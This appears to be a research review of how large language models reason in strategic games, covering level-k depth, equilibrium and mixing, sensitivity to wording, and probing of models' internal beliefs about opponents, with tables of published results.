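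Claude Sonnet 4.6 was exactly right in 41 to 54 percent of trials, but it was within one level in 91 to 100 percent. Its individual steps were mostly correct best responses, but it often took the wrong number of them, usually one too few. In the modified 11–20 game, a level-5 opponent requests 60, and the best response of 58 earns 82. A player who stops one step early also requests 60 and earns only 60.

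Sonnet's errors begin at about the point where the prompt switches from describing the opponent's thinking in ordinary language to naming a level, as in "Your opponent is Level 5". Sonnet may have taken the level as an instruction for its own play. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the new wording from that of greater depth, since both change at the same point.

If researchers studying people assume the wrong starting point for a chain of reasoning, they will miscount the steps behind a choice. These prompts avoid that problem by stating where the chain starts. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) used a rearranged version of the 11–20 game in which a request for 19 is nine steps from 20 instead of one. Participants' messages showed that many did not think of a naive player as someone who always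 asks for 20.

### Predicting an opponent from its description

Models that can reason through many steps usually take only a few when they are free to choose. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli ran the contest with the nine-tenths target again, 100 times per model, and told the models nothing about the other players except that they were human. The most common depth was three steps for o3, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, and four for Qwen 3, DeepSeek V3 and Claude without thinking. But o3-mini usually took nine steps, and Mistral usually took one.

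Some models calculated more levels of reasoning than they ended up using. Claude with thinking did this in 37 percent of runs and o3 in 21 percent. In one run, Claude worked its way down to 3,285 and then returned to 3,650 because "most people use 1–2 levels". It had already calculated the deeper answer, so it chose the shallower one because of a belief about people. The prompt asked for reasoning in numbered levels, which may have encouraged this way of thinking, but the models' depth of reasoning changed only slightly when they had to write out their steps.

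Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli then varied who the opponents were in the ordinary two-thirds contest, with eleven players. The table gives each model's most common depth of reasoning. "Equilibrium" means that the model chose 0 directly.

| Model | Humans | Language models | Experts | Itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| o3-mini | 2 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
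| DeepSeek R1 | 2 | 3 | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 2 | 4 | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 4 | 4 | equilibrium |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2 | equilibrium | 5 | equilibrium |

The table as a whole supports the best-response reading, even though more than half of its entries are equilibrium answers. An equilibrium player would guess 0 against everyone, but none of the models usually guessed 0 against humans.

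A best-responder will play the equilibrium only against strong opponents if it expects only them to play it. Against people like Nagel's students, it should guess about 24. If it expects ten experts to guess 0, it should also guess 0, because any positive guess would lose to them.

The same logic explains why all eight models went to 0 against themselves. A model that expects its copies to stop after three steps should take a fourth, but then it should expect the copies to take a fourth too. This reasoning ends only at 0, where the model has no reason to go lower than its copies.

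Some of the models estimated how many steps other language models would reason. In several runs, Claude with thinking predicted three or four steps and chose to go one step further. Some models predicted that a language model would play about one level above people because it learns from human writing.

This experiment is weak evidence of what models do spontaneously, because the prompt came close to instructing the model to be a level-k best-responder. It defined the levels, told the model to use them, and told it to choose the action with the highest expected payoff given its belief about the opponent.

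A separate study avoids most of this problem. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave the two-thirds contest to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kim set reasoning to the maximum in models where it was adjustable. Kim asked the models for a strategy and step-by-step thinking but never mentioned levels. Depending on the version of the prompt, the opponents were described as humans, other AI models or "AI models like you". Each model answered each version 50 times.

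Twenty-three of the 28 models guessed significantly lower against AI models than against humans. Kim sets aside two of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, because their guesses rose again when the AI opponents were described as "like you". Among the other 21, the typical model's median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against AI models. GPT-5 went from 21.8 to 0, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 20 to 9. Of the five models with no significant difference, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a median of 50 against everyone. Only GPT-4.1 nano had a median of 0 against everyone, as an equilibrium player would.

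The differences suggest that most of these models expect AI opponents to reason further than people do. Kim interprets them as a sign of self-awareness, because the models guessed slightly lower still against opponents "like you", but the results don't support so strong a conclusion.

A guess of 20 is sensible against people of unknown skill because it lies between the target in Nagel's first round and the winning numbers in the newspaper contests. The 12 models that guessed 0 against AI models slightly overestimated their opponents. If the 21 models had played one another with their median guesses, the target would have been about 2.7, and GPT-4 would have won with a guess of 1.

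The labels may simply trigger stock answers. A model may have read that people average in the thirties and that rational players choose 0, and repeat whichever fact fits the label. But knowing how people usually play is a good basis for predicting them, and the model still has to turn that average into a lower guess. The stock-answer explanation is more plausible for the word "expert", where these experiments can't rule it out.

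Agranov et al. (2012) argue in *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels* that people's apparent depth of reasoning in this game also depends heavily on how sophisticated they think their opponents are. Claude and o3's backtracking fits this account, since they calculated more steps than they used.

### Predicting an opponent from its past moves

Players usually aren't told how a real opponent reasons, so Zhang and Sarkar removed the description of the opponent's level and let the models look up 30 of the opponent's past choices. A quantal response formula generated these choices, so the opponent usually made the best response to the level below but sometimes chose something else. The table compares the percentage of correct answers when the prompt described the opponent's level and when the model had to infer it from the least noisy records.

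| Game | Condition | Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen 3.6 27B | Gemma 4 31B | DeepSeek v4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | described | 49 | 91 | 88.5 | 89.5 |
| | inferred | 81 | 90.5 | 90 | 80.5 |
| All-pay auction | described | 54 | 92.5 | 87.5 | 91 |
| | inferred | 14 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| Nash demand | described | 49 | 83.5 | 88 | 86.5 |
| | inferred | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Ring | described | 41 | 86 | 71 | 87 |
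| | inferred | 61 | 64 | 66 | 55 |

The models that rarely failed the Nash demand game when given a description of the opponent almost never passed it without one. Zhang and Sarkar conclude that models find it much harder to infer an opponent's reasoning depth from its play than to follow a description. Performance did drop in the Nash demand game and the all-pay auction, but their scoring probably accounts for a large part of the drop.

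The test counted only the best response to the opponent's single most likely action as correct, whereas a good player would consider the whole record. In the Nash demand game, a level-1 opponent is most likely to demand 19, so the accepted answer is 18. But under the published formula, the opponent demands 19 only about 41 percent of the time, and a demand of 18 earns almost nothing otherwise, for an average payoff of about 5.9. A demand of 15, which is lower than most of the opponent's demands, earns about 10.5 on average. A model that read the record perfectly and best-responded to it would therefore have failed this test.

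The all-pay auction has the same problem on a smaller scale. The accepted bid against a level-1 opponent is 2, but a bid of 3 earns more because the opponent occasionally bids higher. Counting answers one level away as correct raises accuracy in this game from 10–18 percent to 78–90 percent, as one would expect if the models were responding to the whole record.

In the modified 11–20 game, a level-1 opponent requests 68 about 96 percent of the time, so its next request is easy to predict from its record. But the scoring is wrong at the deepest level, level 9. A level-9 opponent requests 52 about 76 percent of the time, so the accepted answer of 50 earns an average of 50 + 24 × 0.76, or about 68.2, while requesting 70 always earns 70. The models requested 70 in 64 of 80 trials. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back on the naive choice, but it was the better reply.

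We therefore can't tell from the low scores whether models predict well or badly. A fairer test would calculate each answer's payoff against the 30 moves the model was shown, as best-response regret does. The high scores with a description are more reliable, because the description specifies exactly what the opponent will do and only one answer is best.

In its written reasoning, DeepSeek mentioned in 66 percent of trials that the opponent was reasoning about its choice, while Sonnet did so in only 6 percent. All four models gave the accepted answer more often when they mentioned this. Sonnet's accuracy was 40 percent in these trials and 19 percent in the rest. This is only a correlation, and a clearer record could have led to both the remark and the right answer.

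Some smaller models don't seem to revise their predictions at all. Teo had Qwen 2.5 models play a public goods game for ten rounds and showed them the other players' contributions after each round. People's contributions fall over time in this game, but the models' stayed flat or rose at every model size. Teo concludes that these models settle on a level for a type of game and keep to it, instead of updating their beliefs as they play. The models are small and old, so the result may not apply to current ones.

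These studies all infer beliefs from choices or written reasoning, while *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) looks for them in a model's internal activity.

### Choosing one action instead of mixing

Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli found no sign that models followed the cycle of best responses in the 11–20 game. Several instead used equilibrium terms and requested an amount between 15 and 20, the range that the mixed-strategy equilibrium covers, particularly when the prompt described the opponent as an expert.

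Models that talked about equilibrium did not always choose an equilibrium action. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli searched 500 explanations per model for key terms. DeepSeek R1 used the word "Nash" in 345 explanations and requested between 15 and 20 in 332 of those. DeepSeek V3 used it in 466 but made a request in that range in only 103.

No model reproduced the equilibrium mix. To match the equilibrium proportions, a player who always asks for 15 would have to change 75 percent of its choices. Against an expert, DeepSeek R1, the closest model, would have had to change 50 percent, o3 69 percent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking 96 percent. The models concentrated on one or a few requests, and raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, hardly changed this.

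Most older models also concentrated their requests, but at the top of the range. Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, ran the game 1,000 times with each of eight models from early 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. All the advanced models except GPT-3.5 mostly asked for 19, which takes one step of reasoning, or 20, which takes none.

The failure to mix is weaker evidence for best response than it looks. In one explanation, o3-mini correctly worked out that every request from 15 to 20 earns 20 on average against an opponent who plays the equilibrium mix, then chose 15 as "the natural focal point". This is a best response to an equilibrium opponent, and a best-responder never needs to randomise between actions with equal expected payoffs. But o3-mini reached its choice by solving for the equilibrium, without predicting anything particular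 about its opponent.

Always asking for the same number is also risky. An opponent who learned that o3-mini always asks for 15 could ask for 14 and collect 34. Later experiments test whether models exploit such patterns in their opponents.

Newer models do much the same. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in matching pennies with lopsided payoffs. One player chooses Top or Bottom and the other chooses Left or Right. In one version, the first player earns $80 for Top and Left, $20 for Bottom and Right, and $10 otherwise. The second player earns $20 when the first earns $10, and $10 otherwise.

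In equilibrium, the first player chooses Top half the time, however large the top prize is, because the second player could exploit any other proportion. The second player chooses Left one time in eight. With reasoning turned on, all six models chose Top in at least 95 percent of trials when the top prize was this large, about as often as people did in the original experiment.

Choosing Top is the best response to an opponent who picks Left and Right equally often, since Top then earns $45 on average and Bottom earns $15. From their choices alone, the models look like level-1 players, but their explanations describe different reasoning. Foster read a random sample of replies, and in every one from Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.8, the model calculated the equilibrium mix and then gave a reason for choosing a single action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then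 continued, "But since I have to pick one".

The models may have had no good way to randomize. In a separate task without an opponent, Foster told them what probability to give each option. When the probabilities were unequal, Haiku and Gemini always chose the option with the higher probability. With access to a random-number generator, all six models closely matched the stated probabilities.

The generator also changed how some models played the game. Haiku used it in nearly every decision, and its choices differed from the equilibrium proportions by an average of 2.2 percentage points. Exact equilibrium play would differ by about 1.9 points in a sample of that size because of random variation. GPT-6 Luna was further off, at 4.8 points. An opponent could make no measurable gain by exploiting either model. When the top prize was large, Gemma 4 used the generator in only 7 percent of decisions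 and kept choosing Top. Best response to a predicted opponent doesn't fully explain how Haiku and Luna played, because they had no information about the other player beyond the rules and both played fairly close to the equilibrium when given a way to randomise.

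## The case that wording and familiarity decide the answer

On this view, a model recognises the kind of game and gives the answer associated with that kind in its training text. Its play may resemble best response or equilibrium play, depending on what people have written about the game.

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, bases a version of this view on bounded rationality, the idea that people approximate because they can't do every calculation a decision requires. Teo writes a human choice as s + δ, where s is the choice standard theory prescribes and δ is the deviation caused by limited calculation. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. In theory the responder should accept any positive offer, but people often reject offers below about 30 percent of the sum, and δ is that difference.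 A language model can retrieve s from textbooks and exam answers without the calculation, so Teo expects its δ to be about zero in famous games. In unfamiliar games, Teo expects the model to deviate in ways that reflect its training text.

Some of the evidence in Teo's own survey doesn't fit this view. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65 percent of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37 percent for people, although textbooks give defection as the solution. As in the beauty contest, a model could be recalling how people play instead of what theory prescribes. Because the view can explain either answer, it is hard to refute, and the most useful tests are ones where the familiar answer is clearly wrong.

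### Famous games and unfamiliar matrices

Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, tested Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model. It solved the textbook games perfectly. They then gave it two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, as random payoff tables with no names or story. The model had to return a mixed strategy for each player in a strict format containing only the probabilities.

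Each answer's score was its exploitability, which adds up how much each player could gain by switching to a best response, then divides by twice the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the table. An equilibrium scores 0, and any score below 0.10 counted as a success. In matching pennies, for example, the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and at equilibrium both players choose heads half the time. If one player instead chose heads 70 percent of the time, the other could gain 0.4 per round by switching. The score would be 0.4 / 4 = 0.10, which just fails. The model had four attempts at each game, and only the best one counted.

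| Percentage of games solved | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Original model, shown three solved examples | 10 | 2 | 0 | not tested |
| Equal probabilities for every action | 18 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Each player's single safest action | 72 | 74 | 28 | 10 |
| After training on 2×2 and 3×3 games | 100 | 97 | 61 | 32 |
| After training, first attempt only | 100 | 84 | 33 | 12 |

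The original model did much worse than a simple rule that picks the action with the best worst case. About two-thirds of random 2×2 zero-sum games have an equilibrium in single actions, so the model, which succeeded 34 percent of the time, missed roughly half or more of these easy cases. It did even worse when given solved examples, which Nie and colleagues take as a sign that it copied a template instead of calculating.

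The comparison with textbook games overstates the role of recall because the games differ in difficulty as well as familiarity. Textbook games usually have simple solutions, such as choosing each action half the time, while a random payoff table may require awkward fractions. A better test would remove the name from a famous game and keep its payoffs. The output format also left no room for written reasoning. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, returned a valid answer only 8 percent of the time, so its near-zero score is weak evidence about its reasoning.

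Training on solved 2×2 and 3×3 games raised success on 5×5 games from 2 to 61 percent. The trained model could not have memorized these answers, because the test games were new and larger than any in its training. It also solved 95 percent of 3×3 games hidden inside 12×12 tables when a careful player would rule out the extra actions, but only 6 percent when the rest of the table held random payoffs. Small models may therefore rely on recall by default, but recall isn't a fixed limit on language models. In Foster's study, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.8 could reason before answering, and they worked out equilibrium probabilities in their explanations.

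### Familiar games with new payoffs

In *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games*, Silva (2024) changed the payoffs of rock-paper-scissors so that the equilibrium was to play scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter of the time each. The model answered much as it had for the ordinary game, as one would expect if it were recalling that game's solution.

In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) tried a similar change on newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.3. They tripled the stakes whenever rock met paper, which made scissors the safest action. In the new equilibrium, a player chooses scissors 60 percent of the time and rock and paper 20 percent each. Over 24 rounds, the stronger models adapted better, but many still chose the three actions about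 equally often.

Choosing all three moves with equal probability is right for the ordinary game, but in the new one it fits neither equilibrium reasoning nor best response to a predicted opponent. An equilibrium player would favour scissors. A best-responder who expected an opponent to choose all three equally often would always play paper, which earns (3 − 1) / 3 ≈ 0.67 per round. The models' near-zero scores add little to this evidence, because two copies of a model would average zero against each other whether both played the equilibrium or both chose at random.

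Georgousis and colleagues also turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where two hunters earn the most if both hunt the stag, but either can catch a hare alone. The game has two equilibria, one where both hunt the stag and one where both hunt hares. Many models moved towards cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 often remained cautious.

This result is weaker evidence about recall, because hunting hares is the best response for a player who expects the partner to do the same. The cautious models may have understood the new payoffs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 had already cooperated with copies of themselves in all 16 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, so their cooperation in the stag hunt doesn't show that they noticed any change. When the researchers kept the prisoner's dilemma payoffs and changed only the action names, the stronger models played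 much as before, but Mistral Large became erratic.

The responder in an ultimatum game already knows the offer, so it doesn't need to predict anything. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, used this decision to test twelve models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. In the standard version, the players split 100 points. In a modified version, a responder who rejects the offer receives 40 points, so it should reject any offer below 40.

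Only one of the twelve models, a small one trained on the output of DeepSeek R1, placed its threshold at 40. It was also the only model in the study trained to reason. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, losing 7 and 3 points. Its threshold was close to the one-third that researchers usually report for people, which strongly suggests recall. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including 10 points when it could have had 40. It may have applied the textbook rule of accepting any positive offer or ignored the new payoff.

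Bin Tareaf asked each model whether it recognised the experiments, and the replies did not predict how it played. If these models worked by recognising a game and retrieving its answer, the ones that could name the game should have played differently from the rest.

### The kind of game and the final round

Teo had Qwen 2.5 models play a public goods game that either lasted a known number of rounds or continued after each round with a stated probability. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens, out of 20, when the end was uncertain. A strategic player might do the same, because cooperation is worth more when others may be able to reward it later. But the model did not contribute less in a known final round, as a strategic player should. Teo concludes that it had learned to associate indefinite games with cooperation and did not reason backwards from the end.

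When Teo told the same model the other players' average contribution, it did respond, giving roughly 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more for each extra token they gave, much as people do. Teo calls this a best response, but a player earns the most by contributing nothing, whatever the others give, so the pattern looks more like reciprocity.

The last-round defection that Affonso found in many newer models may be weaker evidence against recall than it seems, because Bin Tareaf's results show that a model can defect in the last round without any reason to. In one version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, he changed the payoffs so that cooperating was better in every round, whatever the other player did. Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32 percent of final rounds. Three of the ten models with usable data showed some defection of this kind.

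A likely explanation is that these models had learned the common advice to defect at the end. Affonso's models may have calculated that defection would increase their payoff, or followed the same advice in a game where it happened to be correct. Testing them on Bin Tareaf's version would help show which. Cooperation in a final round doesn't prove recall either, since a model may put some weight on the other player's payoff.

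### Reasoning depth that changes with the game and the persona

If a model's depth of reasoning were a stable ability, it should carry over between games. *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) estimated this depth for 22 models in 13 game settings. The method combines noisy best response with the cognitive hierarchy model and, for each game, fits a separate number for how strongly players respond to payoffs. The table shows the estimated average number of reasoning steps in the basic versions of three types of game.

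| Model | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed-motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 1.31 | 3.55 | 3.35 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.13 | 3.39 | 1.33 |
| GPT-4o | 1.54 | 0.60 | 1.67 |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning had equally uneven effects. It raised the estimate for Claude 3 Opus from 1.13 to 4.26 in the competitive game and lowered it from 3.39 to 0.27 in the cooperative one.

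Such large swings fit the idea that each type of game triggers its own answer, but the estimates may also mistake preferences for shallow reasoning. Mixed-motive games include the prisoner's dilemma, where even one step of reasoning leads to defection. The method cannot represent a player who cooperates on purpose, so it treats cooperation as noise. An estimate of 0.14 steps implies that o1 chose at random about 87 percent of the time, which is hard to believe of a model that averaged 4.74 steps elsewhere.

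Jia and colleagues also gave the models personas with details such as sex, age, religion and sexual orientation. GPT-4o's estimated depth was higher for female personas than for male ones, and Gemma 2's was higher for heterosexual personas than for others. These details carry no information about the payoffs or the opponent, so neither best response nor equilibrium play explains the change. The models may have predicted what such a person would choose and then chosen that. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, because the researchers tested many traits across many models.

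### Changing only the words

*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) defines strategic robustness as making the same choices when the wording changes but the payoffs do not. It reanalyses an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 played four games, presented either as a business matter or as sharing between friends. Cooperation was about 31 percentage points higher when the games were presented as sharing between friends.

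*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tests 82 models on a vote in which the outcome depended on whether enough participants chose the same option, and the individual's interest conflicted with the group's. The models favoured option B in 4.3 percent of answers under one description of the vote and 68.8 percent under another that was logically equivalent.

Some models are much more sensitive to wording than others. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun reworded their bluffing game, Claude Haiku kept bluffing about 59 percent of the time, while GPT-4o mini's bluffing rate rose from 8 percent to about 65 percent.

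*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models in this group of studies. It presents 490 prisoner's dilemmas as stories about high-stakes uses of AI. In one, two rival defence ministers each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. The details and exact payoffs vary, but defection is always the dominant choice, so a player who cares only about its own payoff should defect every time.

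Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 98 percent of these stories, Gemini 3 Pro in 9 percent and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2 percent, so the story hardly mattered for these three models. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 59 percent, so its choice depended either on the story or on chance. The difference between Claude and Grok probably comes from how their developers trained them to weigh other people's interests, rather than from recall or predictions about the opponent.

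Even the order of the options can matter. When Bin Tareaf listed the two actions in reverse order, cooperation fell by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1. Such large effects were uncommon. Changes that only rearranged existing information had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 for changes to what the models were told or how they had to answer.

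### A changed belief or a recalled answer

Many of these effects are compatible with best response. A friend is more likely to cooperate than a business rival, which in a stag hunt is a good reason to cooperate too. In the vote, the right choice depends on how many others choose option B. If everyone reads a description that makes B sound natural, an agent that predicts well should expect more votes for B and may be right to vote for it too.

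This defence doesn't apply to one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, because defection is dominant there. It also doesn't apply to the order of the options, which gives a model no information about its opponent unless the opponent sees the same list and is likely to be influenced by its order.

Models can also rely on wording in place of missing facts when there is no opponent. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) compares choices between a safe and a risky option. With no extra information, the models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the text described outcomes as losses instead of gains. GPT-4.1's gap fell below 10 points once it could read four cards with extra information. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick still had gaps of 28 to 66 points with the cards, so missing information can't explain most of their response to the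 wording.

An experimenter can separate belief from recall by stating exactly how the opponent chooses and using a game in which each explanation predicts different behavior. The modified rock-paper-scissors game works well for this. For example, the opponent could be a program that picks each action a third of the time, and the experimenter could say so in the prompt.

| How the model chooses | Rock (%) | Paper (%) | Scissors (%) |
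|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the program | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Equilibrium of the modified game | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Recalled answer to the ordinary game | 33 | 33 | 33 |

The experimenter can then change the story, the action names and their order while keeping the description of the program the same. The prompt fixes the model's belief about its opponent, so a best-responder should keep playing paper, whatever it is now called. If the model's choices change, it is responding to the wording. The model should also have access to a random-number generator, as in Foster's experiment.

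Renaming a game may not prevent a model from recalling it. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguises tic-tac-toe as a game based on a magic square, a grid of numbers in which every row, column and diagonal has the same sum. The moves and their consequences are the same as in tic-tac-toe, so a model that recognizes the game can still use positions it has memorized.

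Real opponents don't come with a complete description, so the experimenter must measure the model's belief about them separately. One way is to ask for a prediction in one run and a choice in another, so that stating the prediction doesn't influence the choice. If a new story changes both, and the new choice is the best response to the new prediction, belief is the better explanation. If the choice changes and the prediction doesn't, the wording must have affected the choice in some other way. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) estimates, after each sentence of a model's reasoning, what the model expects of its opponent and how likely the model itself is to defect. These estimates could show whether the belief changes before the intended move does.

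Bin Tareaf's study also shows that a hidden cue can be mistaken for recall. Pairs drawn from a group of 24 agents tried to choose the same name from a list of ten, and several models agreed on the first name on the list from the first interaction. He initially concluded that they were retrieving a known result instead of negotiating. But every agent had seen the names in the same order. When he shuffled the list separately for each agent, most of the models still settled on a shared name, but those that had agreed immediately before needed 75 to 129 interactions.

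## Do a model's beliefs about its opponent drive its choices?

A model might state a sensible prediction about its opponent whether it best-responds, plays the equilibrium or recalls an answer, so a prediction that fits the choice is weak evidence of best-responding. To count as best-responding, the model must also change its choice whenever a change in its belief makes a different action better.

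Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu ran the most detailed experiments on this question in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*. They used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B because researchers can inspect their internal workings. All three models are far behind the strongest models of December 2026, and in the main experiments they had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning.

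### From a belief to a choice

The models played games with two actions per player. Each prompt gave the payoffs and a record of up to 30 past rounds, and the opponent played A with a fixed probability that the model had to estimate. One of the sample prompts contains these payoffs for the model:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Model plays A | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| Model plays B | 8.5 | 4.2 |

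Suppose the opponent has played A in 7 of 10 rounds, and the model believes it will play A again with probability 70 percent.

- Playing A earns 0.7 × 3.7 + 0.3 × 9.1 = 5.32 on average.
- Playing B earns 0.7 × 8.5 + 0.3 × 4.2 = 7.21 on average.

The best response is B. With a belief of 30 percent, it would be A, which would earn 7.48 against 5.49 for B. The best response changes from A to B at 50.5 percent, so a rough belief is good enough if it is on the correct side of that point.

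In another sample prompt, B is dominant because it earns the model 9.6 instead of 4.2 if the opponent plays A, and 7.9 instead of 4.4 if the opponent plays B. Sobotka and colleagues drew the payoffs at random, so the model has a dominant action in about half of all games.

### Stated and decoded beliefs

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces lists of numbers called hidden states. A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights using games in which they know the right answer, then test the probe on new games.

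Sobotka and colleagues trained probes on the model's hidden states from just before it chose its action. One probe estimated the probability that the opponent would play A, which they call the model's internal belief. In a separate prompt, they asked the model to state the same probability in words.

The decoded beliefs were more accurate than the stated ones in four of five comparisons. The comparisons covered the matrix games, a version of poker, and The Chameleon, a word game in which one player doesn't know the secret word and tries to hide that. The exception was beliefs about the secret word, for which the researchers could not train an ordinary probe.

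A probe is trained to predict the truth about the opponent, not what the model expects. It detects information in the model whether or not the model uses it. Sobotka and colleagues acknowledge this and define belief accordingly.

They also trained a linear formula directly on the payoffs and past moves, without a language model. It estimated the opponent's strategy nearly as accurately as the probe did, because a count of past moves is already a good estimate. The belief decoded in the matrix games may therefore be little more than that count. For harder targets, such as the game's equilibrium, the probe did well but the formula did no better than chance, so the models had done some processing beyond what the formula could do.

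### What the decoded beliefs could have earned

In 1,000 matrix games, Sobotka and colleagues compared each model's expected payoff with what it would have earned by best-responding to its decoded belief. Best-responding would have earned more in about 95 percent of games. Llama 3.1 70B closed only 34.4 percent of the gap between random and optimal play, and best-responding to its decoded belief would have achieved 96.2 percent of the improvement still available. Stated beliefs showed the same pattern.

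The 95 percent figure measures how often the models fell short, but not by how much. The comparison used the probabilities a model gave to each action, and with two actions, always choosing the better one beats any mixture, even one that chooses it 99 percent of the time. The figure is therefore close to the share of games in which the decoded belief pointed to the better action. However, Sobotka and colleagues report that their conclusion also holds when they count only each model's most likely action.

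Llama's 34.4 percent is more informative. It corresponds to choosing the better action about 67 percent of the time when games are weighted by their stakes, compared with 50 percent for choosing at random.

Failure to use beliefs can't fully explain this result. With the random payoffs and opponents that Sobotka and colleagues describe, a player with no belief about the opponent would close about 62 percent of the gap by taking the dominant action whenever there is one and tossing a coin in every other game. Llama did much worse, so it almost certainly missed many dominant actions.

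The model's preference for the letter A explains part of the shortfall. The model often chose A with a probability above 90 percent when A was the best response to the decoded belief, but its probability of choosing B when B was the best response was much lower and varied widely. It still preferred the letter A when the researchers listed B first.

### Changing the belief from inside

Steering changes a model's hidden states while it runs to test whether a belief affects its choices. Sobotka and colleagues added a scaled copy of the probe's weights to the hidden state, which pushed the model toward a different belief about how the opponent plays without changing the prompt. They then compared the model's choices under steering with its choices in a game where the opponent actually played that way.

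In the matrix games, steering moved choices closer to the target in around 70 percent of trials, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. In poker, it had almost no reliable effect on gpt-oss 20B.

The result in the matrix games is evidence that beliefs have some influence on choices, since steering would have no consistent effect on a model that ignored its opponent. The influence may have been weak because the models make poor use of an accurate belief, or because the probe found only part of what they use to represent the opponent. Even a perfect best-responder would choose the same action after steering in any game with a dominant action.

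Sobotka and colleagues also wrote the decoded belief into the prompt. This changed the models' choices considerably and reduced their preference for A, but it did not consistently raise payoffs. A model that can best-respond well should usually do better when given an accurate prediction, so these models also seem to have had trouble calculating the best response.

In a related experiment, the opponent was one of two types, and the models had to work out which. Llama chose a best response 94 percent of the time in the version where its hidden states revealed the least about the opponent's type. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that Llama may have reacted directly to past moves and payoffs, without identifying the type. But the opponents in that version followed equilibrium strategies. Either action is a best response to a mixed equilibrium strategy, so a high score may mean little.

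### Keeping a belief up to date

A best-responder in a repeated game also has to revise its belief about its opponent, and Bayes' rule gives the correct size of each revision. In one prompt, the first type of opponent has a 28 percent chance of playing A and the second type has a 63 percent chance. Each time the opponent plays A, the odds that it is the second type should be multiplied by 0.63 / 0.28 = 2.25, however many rounds have passed.

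Sobotka and colleagues measured the correlation between these correct revisions and the actual changes in the decoded beliefs. The correlation fell below half its initial value by round 10 in the matrix games, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. Llama's revisions were about the right size in early rounds but too small later.

Slow updating does little harm in these matrix games because the opponent never changes its strategy, so a belief formed in the first ten rounds is usually good enough. If the opponent changed its strategy in round 15, the same model could keep best-responding to the old one.

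### Newer models and reasoning

Sobotka and colleagues couldn't inspect the hidden states of commercial models, but they compared GPT-5.4 mini's stated beliefs with its choices. In two-action games, the model earned about as much as it would have by best-responding to those beliefs. Best-responding would have raised its payoff in only 8.5 percent of trials, compared with 28.1 percent in three-action games.

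GPT-5.4 mini acted on its beliefs in the simplest games without writing out its reasoning, so a model doesn't need written reasoning to do so. The older models probably failed in those games largely because they were less capable. But the gap between beliefs and choices returned when the games had just one more action, which suggests that capability alone doesn't remove it.

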